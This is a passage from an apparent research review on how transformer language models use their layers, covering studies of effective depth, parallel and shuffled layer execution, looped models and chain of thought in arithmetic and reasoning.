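Larger models changed sign at a later layer but at a similar relative depth, between 56% and 75% of the way up in all but one case. The distilled models reason better than the others but didn't change sign any later. Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from writing longer solutions, not from deeper computation for each token.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that effective depth doesn't increase with difficulty. This is clearer from GSM8K to AIME24 than from HellaSwag to GSM8K. The sign changed later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models, usually by three or four layers, but later on AIME24 than on GSM8K in only three. Models may use slightly more layers for mathematics than for everyday text, but no more for harder mathematics than for easier mathematics. The other measures don't consistently show an increase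 even from HellaSwag to GSM8K, and Hu and colleagues warn that these measures are somewhat unstable. For the smallest distilled model, one of them gave an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24.

The three measures locate the point where the model's prediction starts to take its final form, but they don't test whether a layer uses another layer's result.

### Looking at single tokens

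Averaging the number of layers used per token over a written solution can hide calculations that need more layers. If a tenth of the tokens need ten extra layers, the average rises by only one layer. If hard problems contain the same share of these tokens as easy ones, the average doesn't change with difficulty.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* avoids this problem by asking for a single word. Each short family story contains a chain of two to ten relations, and the model must name the relation between two of the people, such as "grandson". In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also answered poorly.

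The researchers then changed one relation in a story and copied the original vectors back at different layers to find where the model used that relation. With longer chains, models generally started moving information between positions earlier and used more layers to do it. This is some evidence that models adapt their use of layers to the problem, though part of the pattern disappeared in stories with more varied relations.

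The difference became clearer when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories: answers to harder stories appeared in later layers. These models handled chains of up to ten relations but did worse on chains of 11 to 15, perhaps because they had no layers left. When the researchers fine-tuned only the attention weights, the models handled the longer chains, and their answers appeared at about the same depth for every length. However, the longest stories contained more sibling relations, which often leave the answer unchanged, so these stories may have been easier than their length suggests.

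The number of layers a model needs also varies between tokens in ordinary text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that models settle on words such as "the" in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question is several tokens long, the first token takes the most layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a worked solution by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which settled on the tokens after "+" and "=" in later layers.

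Chen, Peng and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect solutions. Across eight model variants and four difficult benchmarks, solutions with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69. Each correlation uses only five groups of solutions, and the values range from −0.66 to 0.98. A token may also settle late because two candidates stay close until the end, which doesn't require a longer chain.

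### Agents over several turns

*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) reports much larger changes in depth use when models work as agents, planning, using tools and reading the tools' output over several turns. Cui and Luo applied the layer-skipping test to records of agents researching, programming and working with tables. In a programming task, Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed only a few strong dependencies between layers on the first turn. By the fourth turn, strong dependencies extended through most of the model, and layers 10 to 45 of 48 had much more influence on later tokens.

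The same change appeared in two separate sets of tasks and in a second model, Minimax-M2. Cui and Luo conclude that models use more of their depth on more complex tasks.

The length of the text could also produce this result. The text grows with every turn, and the researchers recorded the largest effect at any position. If each position has a 1% chance of a large effect, a text of 100 tokens will contain at least one 63% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens almost always will. The maximum would therefore rise even if the model treated every token as before. Measuring the same number of positions on each turn would remove this problem, and adding irrelevant text to the first turn would show whether length alone has an effect. Cui and Luo also give effective depth for each kind of task, but not for each turn, so those figures can't show whether length is the cause.

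### A short chain for each calculation

Layer order could matter for mathematics even if harder problems don't use more layers in sequence. The model might run a short chain of steps across its layers for every token, with about the same number of steps each time. To continue "42*3=", it might fetch the two numbers, combine them and turn the result into a digit. A harder problem would need more of these calculations, but the model could write down each result before starting the next, so the written solution would get longer without lengthening the chain for each token. Running the middle layers in parallel would break the chain at every token.

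Part of this explanation comes from Csordás and colleagues, who suggest that models process everything with a fixed circuit, and that chain of thought makes up for the lack of composition by moving composition into the text. The connection to parallel execution is an inference. The explanation fits the circuits for addition in Llama 3 models, which span only a few layers near the middle. It also explains why the distilled models reason better without greater effective depth, and why models trained to answer arithmetic problems immediately do use more layers.

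A strictly fixed circuit doesn't fit all the evidence, because some models use more layers for longer family stories, and Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 4 and 5 and multiply the sum by 3 before writing anything. The number of layers used in sequence probably varies, up to a fairly low limit. Such a limit would produce the sharp fall in accuracy from two-hop to three-hop questions when models must answer immediately. *Layer-Order Inversion* complicates this explanation for stored facts, because a likely answer can appear before the first hop is complete.

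Researchers could test the explanation on written solutions. They would run a block of middle layers in parallel, give the model a correct solution up to each equals sign, and have it complete only that calculation. If the explanation is right, the model should get products of the same size wrong equally often in easy and hard problems. If it made more errors in hard problems, the chain would have to depend on more than the current calculation. Equal error rates wouldn't prove that the chain exists, because they would also occur if arithmetic were merely fragile.

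### Pairs that reach the first half

The benchmark results of Calvo González and colleagues offer a rough check on the claim that late layers depend little on one another. As they extended the pairs to earlier layers, MMLU scores fell sharply at about the point where the pairs entered the first half of the model. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so its first half ends at layer 13. It scored 55% when the pairs started at layer 15 and 47% when they started at layer 13. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the first half ends at layer 15, and its score began to drop sharply when the pairs started at layer 12 instead of 14.

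We would expect this if layers build on one another's results in the first half of the model but make little use of them in the second. Neither group tested this link, so it is an inference. The match is also only approximate, because Llama 2 7B could run one pair of layers from its first half in parallel with almost no loss.

Each step down also added another pair, so the drop might reflect the number of pairs rather than their position. Position does matter for perplexity, which was lowest when the pairs ended near the top. But the chat version of Llama 2 7B lost far less on MMLU, so extending pairs into the first half of the layers doesn't always cause a collapse.

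GSM8K fits the pattern less well. Qwen3 4B lost much of its GSM8K score, but almost none of its MMLU score, when five pairs of layers, only ten of its 36 layers, were run in parallel. If the pairs ended a few layers below the top, as in the two Llama models, all ten layers were in the second half. Arithmetic may therefore depend on small but essential results that late layers pass to one another. A measure based on the size of whole updates could easily miss these results.

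A better test would move a fixed-size block of parallel layers up through the model and measure accuracy on easy and hard problems at each position. If the model uses the same short sequence of layers for both, the block should reduce accuracy most at the same position. If harder problems need a longer sequence, accuracy on them should also fall when the block is higher up, where it no longer affects easy problems.

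## Whether restoring serial steps restores the lost ability

If running layers in parallel harms arithmetic by removing serial steps, restoring some of them should help arithmetic more than it helps other tasks. A fair comparison uses the fraction of its lost score that each task recovers, because GSM8K loses the most points and so has the most to regain.

### Feeding the output back into the block

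Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, averaged their outputs, and fed the average back into the same layers. On the second pass, each layer could use what the others had added on the first. In their painting analogy, a painter who specialises in wheels may add nothing until the body of a car is on the canvas.

The median benchmark score was clearly higher with three passes than with one, except when the block was a single layer, where extra passes just repeat that layer. Looping did the least harm of any intervention tested in both Llama 2 7B and BERT, and running the layers in random order did only slightly more.

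The researchers comment only on the median, which is a poor guide to GSM8K, so the gain is not yet evidence that serial steps restore arithmetic. Looped BERT also sometimes scored higher than intact BERT, so some of the benefit may not come from repairing damage. Repetition doesn't help every model, and the intact Llama 2's scores fell when the researchers repeated layers two or three times.

Sun and colleagues also tried from 1 to 28 passes. The best number of passes rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers run in parallel, except when that was 29 or 31 of the 32 layers.

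### Larger updates or restored chains

We would expect this trend if wider blocks need more steps in sequence. But averaging shrinks every update, and repeated passes also undo that. In the linear case, let S = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₘ. One averaged pass multiplies the residual stream by I + S/m, and r passes multiply it by

(I + S/m)ʳ = I + (r/m)S + [r(r − 1)/(2m²)]S² + higher powers of S.

The S² term contains A₂A₁ and the other two-layer products that parallel execution removed. The S term contains the single updates, which reach their full size when r equals m. The model might therefore do best with about m passes even on a task that needs no chains.

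The restored-chain explanation predicts the same trend. With r passes through a block of width m, the coefficient of S² is roughly half of (r/m)², so a wider block needs more passes to restore a chain that still has only two steps. The proportionality is therefore consistent with both explanations.

For a block of ten layers, the strength of each term relative to the ordinary sequence is as follows.

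| Way of running the layers | Single update | Two-layer product | Three-layer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, one pass | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged, three passes | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Averaged, ten passes | 1 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Summed, one pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled, mean over all orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Running the averaged layers three times instead of once mostly makes the total update larger. In the toy example where each of ten layers adds a tenth of what it receives, an input of 1 becomes 1.1 after one averaged pass and 1.331 after three. Of that 0.231 increase, 0.2 comes from adding the original update of 0.1 twice more, and only 0.031 comes from later passes acting on what earlier passes added. Ten passes give 2.59, the same as running the ten layers in sequence.

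Ten averaged passes also come close to the average shuffle, which may be why looping and random order did the least harm. Both add chains of layers in the wrong order, and looping also adds chains in which a layer acts on its own output.

Summing the updates in one pass would tell the explanations apart, because every update would keep its full size but no chains would be restored. In the a, b, c example, one summed pass gives a + b, while two averaged passes give a + b + ¼c. If looping restored more of the lost GSM8K score than summing did, and both restored the HellaSwag score equally well, missing chains would be the likely cause.

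The comparison with HellaSwag is necessary because looping might beat summing even on a task with no chain of steps. Summed layers may all add the same missing feature, whereas looped layers can stop adding it once it is present.

Runs with different numbers of passes would be more informative than a single control. If researchers summed the layers' updates in each pass and divided by the number of passes, each layer's individual contribution would keep its full size. The strength of each two-layer product would rise from 0 with one pass to a quarter with two and three eighths with four. Performance on a task that depends on chains of layers should therefore improve as passes are added.

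Calvo González and colleagues have already run large blocks of layers with summed updates, but they measured the effect only by perplexity. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity to 9.1, close to the 9.3 from running the same number of layers in parallel. The results are similar even though shuffling preserves many two-layer products and summing preserves none, so these products may matter little for ordinary text. Alternatively, shuffling also adds chains of layers in the wrong order, which may cancel the products' benefit.

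### From one block to pairs

Splitting a large block into pairs also restores most of its chains and keeps every update at full size. With 24 layers, the groupings compare as follows.

| Grouping | Two-layer products lost, out of 276 | Longest possible chain |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve pairs | 12 | 12 |
| Eight groups of three | 24 | 8 |
| One block | 276 | 1 |

Calvo González and colleagues found that running layers in parallel in groups of three worked less well than running them in pairs, as expected if the harm comes from layers being unable to use each other's output. To test the effect on arithmetic, researchers could run the same layers as one parallel block, then in threes, then in pairs, and measure how much of the lost accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag returns at each stage. If the loss of serial order is the main cause, GSM8K should recover a larger share of its lost accuracy than HellaSwag.

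### Training the parallel layers

Fine-tuning can recover some of a model's lost accuracy without restoring any serial steps. Calvo González and colleagues ran six pairs of layers in Llama 3.2 3B in parallel, which reduced the serial steps from 28 to 22 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.1% to 46.9% (83.6% of the original score). They then trained only the paired layers on general text. Accuracy rose to 53.0% (94.4% of the original) after 8,192 training steps, and further training brought no improvement.

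Corrected for chance, retention rose from 71% to 90%, so the model recovered about two thirds of the lost ability. A shortage of steps alone can't explain the part of the loss that was recovered, because the model still had only 22 steps. The layers had either adapted to their new inputs or divided the work differently.

The original version of the paper reports this recovery only for MMLU, so it doesn't show whether arithmetic would recover too. Fine-tuning after layer deletion recovered most, but not all, of the lost GSM8K score in Llama and Qwen. A full recovery under parallel execution would show that the remaining steps are enough for the task, but not that the intact model didn't use chains, because training could move the second step of a broken chain to a later layer.

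### Models trained with staggered layers

In *StagFormer*, Cutler, Kandoor and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with the two halves of the layer stack running in parallel. The lower half processes each token as usual. The upper half starts from the token's original vector and uses an extra attention step to read the lower half's results, but only for earlier tokens. A result from the lower half therefore reaches the upper half one token late.

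The table gives scores in percent for two ordinary models and three staggered ones. SQuAD v2 consists of questions about passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer.

| Test | 18 layers | 36 layers | Two stacks of 18 | Three of 12 | Four of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 49.8 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 60.1 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.8 | 34.6 | 36.3 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
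| WinoGrande | 53.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| SQuAD v2 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 44.4 | 13.7 | 33.1 |

With two stacks, the model matched or beat the ordinary 36-layer model on all five tests. Cutler and colleagues think this is partly because the extra attention weights make up for what staggering loses. Three and four stacks did worse, but lack of depth can't be the only reason, because four stacks beat three on SQuAD v2 by almost 20 points.

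Staggering mostly delays serial steps rather than removing them. A chain of steps can still run through all 36 layers if it moves to a later token halfway, and a model trained this way can learn to allow for the delay. Arithmetic would be a harder test because the answer has to begin immediately after the equals sign, so the last position would have only 18 layers to collect and combine the numbers. Cutler and colleagues didn't include a mathematics benchmark.

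### Adding steps without adding weights

Looped language models pass the text through the same layers several times, which adds serial steps without adding stored knowledge. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters with smaller models that ran once or repeatedly, up to a total of 24 steps. They tested recall with questions that had no supporting text. Scores are in percent.

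| Model | Recall of facts | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 11.2 | 29.3 |
| 12 layers, once | 8.2 | 26.7 |
| 12 layers, twice | 9.3 | 34.3 |
| 12 layers, only the middle ones repeated | 11.0 | 28.3 |
| 4 layers, once | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 layers, six times | 6.7 | 24.8 |

Saunshi and colleagues calculate how far looping a small model closes the gap between its single-pass score and the 24-layer model's score. Looping the four-layer model closes 52% of the gap on recall and 77% on word problems. Looping the 12-layer model closes 37% and 282%, but the 282% is inflated because the gap on word problems was only 2.6 points.

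Repeating only the middle layers reverses the pattern, closing 94% of the gap on recall and 62% of the gap on word problems. This design is the most similar to the experiments on middle layers, so the result is evidence against a simple division between reasoning and memory. The evidence is weak because the gap on word problems is only 2.6 points.

*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, October 2026) gives a firmer comparison, with larger gaps and the same benchmarks as the parallel experiments. It compares a 24-layer model, a looped model with 24 layers and a 72-layer model, all trained on the same data. The looped model was stopped after three passes so that it also takes 72 steps. The table gives scores in percent. DROP is a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic.

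| Test | 24 layers | 24 layers, three passes | 72 layers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 94 |
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 91 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 91 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 | 81 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.2 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 49 |
| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 | 15 |

On GSM8K, repeating the same layers helps nearly as much as adding 48 layers would. On HellaSwag it helps very little, so the larger model's advantage there must come mainly from its extra weights. We would expect this contrast if mathematics depended more on serial steps. However, the looped model took about four times as much computation to train as the ordinary 24-layer model, which may account for some of its gains.

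Ordinary text prediction falls between the two. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) found in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* that a 410-million-parameter model with four passes predicted text as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter model, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion parameters.

### More than the number of steps

Looping also improves mathematics when the number of steps stays the same. The 12-layer model run twice scored five points higher on word problems than a model with 24 separate layers, despite having half the weights. Saunshi and colleagues also trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive groups of four layers towards similar weights. Its score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on word problems, but only from 11.2% to 12.5% on recall.

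*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar result for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Four layers run six times did better at modular arithmetic than 24 separate layers. Applying the same operation repeatedly seems to help with mathematics, perhaps because the model has to learn that operation only once. Comparing a looped model with a shallower one therefore measures the combined effect of repetition and extra steps.

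What gets repeated also matters. *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares designs that repeat different parts of each layer. One design did best at symbolic and analytical reasoning, and the other at language and reading comprehension. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), layers can learn how often to repeat, and later layers repeated more than early ones. This contrasts with the weak dependence between late layers that Csordás and colleagues found in standard models.

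### Facts, arithmetic and too many passes

The most direct support for the claim that loops help reasoning more than memory comes from small models trained on synthetic data. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such models on details of fictional people. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter. On arithmetic modulo 23 with 24 operations and no written intermediate steps, a two-layer model scored 7.5% when its layers were run once and 78.0% when they were run six times. A model with twelve separate layers scored 34.8%.

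The same researchers trained Ouro, a family of larger looped models that normally make four passes. Accuracy on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions rose from 31% after one pass to 79% after four, while accuracy on global facts rose only from 36% to 39%. Other subjects fit this contrast between math and factual recall less well, with high-school geography rising from 44% to 82% and abstract algebra only from 27% to 36%.

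Stopping a looped model after one pass also makes the later passes look more useful than they are, because the model has learned to spread its computation over four passes. Marchenko and colleagues' looped model scored 60.7% on GSM8K after one pass, compared with 69.1% for the ordinary model with the same number of layers.

Ouro gets worse at mathematics when it makes more passes than it did in training. The 2.6-billion-parameter base model scored 79.6% on HellaSwag with four passes and 79.5% with eight. The version trained to write out its reasoning fell from 76.4% to 39.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The mathematics score fell far more even though no serial step was missing, which supports the view that mathematics is fragile under any unfamiliar computation. Long solutions may magnify the difference because errors in them compound.

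Tasks that require chaining facts give clearer evidence that successive passes build on one another. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied small looped models that had to chain facts stored in their weights. The intermediate entities became readable in order. One model trained with six passes needed four passes to reach 80% accuracy on six-hop questions and all six to reach it on twelve-hop questions.

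Replacing the part of the residual stream that represents one intermediate entity changed the later entities and the final answer. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. The later steps were therefore using the entity's identity.

Single facts also became readable gradually over several passes, but this depended on how the models were trained. When they were trained to answer after every pass, almost all the information was readable after the first pass. Slow recall therefore doesn't show that a fact requires a chain of steps.

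### Steps carried in text

Chain of thought is another way to add serial steps. Once a model has written an intermediate result, its lowest layers can use it on the next pass, even if the result first appeared in a late layer. Saunshi and colleagues describe chain of thought as a loop that produces one token at a time, and prove that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops.

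If a shortage of serial steps limits mathematics more than judgements of meaning, writing out the reasoning should help mathematics more. Zhu and colleagues tested a judgement of meaning by giving a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B pairs of questions and asking whether the two meant the same thing. A simple classifier could predict the eventual answer from the model's internal state almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They conclude that the written reasoning hardly affected the result.

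Minitron, the pruned version of Llama that Shrestha and colleagues tested, kept far more of its arithmetic ability on GSM8K, where it could write out its working, than on short sums that it had to answer immediately.

Writing out intermediate steps can't fully make up for serial computation missing within each token. The 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro scored 71.6% on OlympiadBench with four passes through its layers per token and 2.2% with one, although it could write a long solution in both cases. Llama 2 also wrote out its working in the clothing problem, but it had to compute 42 × 3 within the altered layers.

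Smaller written steps might help if parallel execution breaks only the longer chains. Researchers could have the parallel model calculate 42 × 3 directly, and then as 40 × 3, 2 × 3 and 120 + 6. If the smaller calculations succeeded, the model would still be able to bring two numbers together and then combine them. If they failed as often as the direct calculation, even that short chain would probably be broken. Smaller calculations are also easier to memorize, so the researchers would need to repeat the test on a model that runs its layers in order, with enough noise added to make it equally inaccurate on 42 × 3. Splitting the calculation should help the parallel model more than the noisy one only if the length of the chain is the problem.
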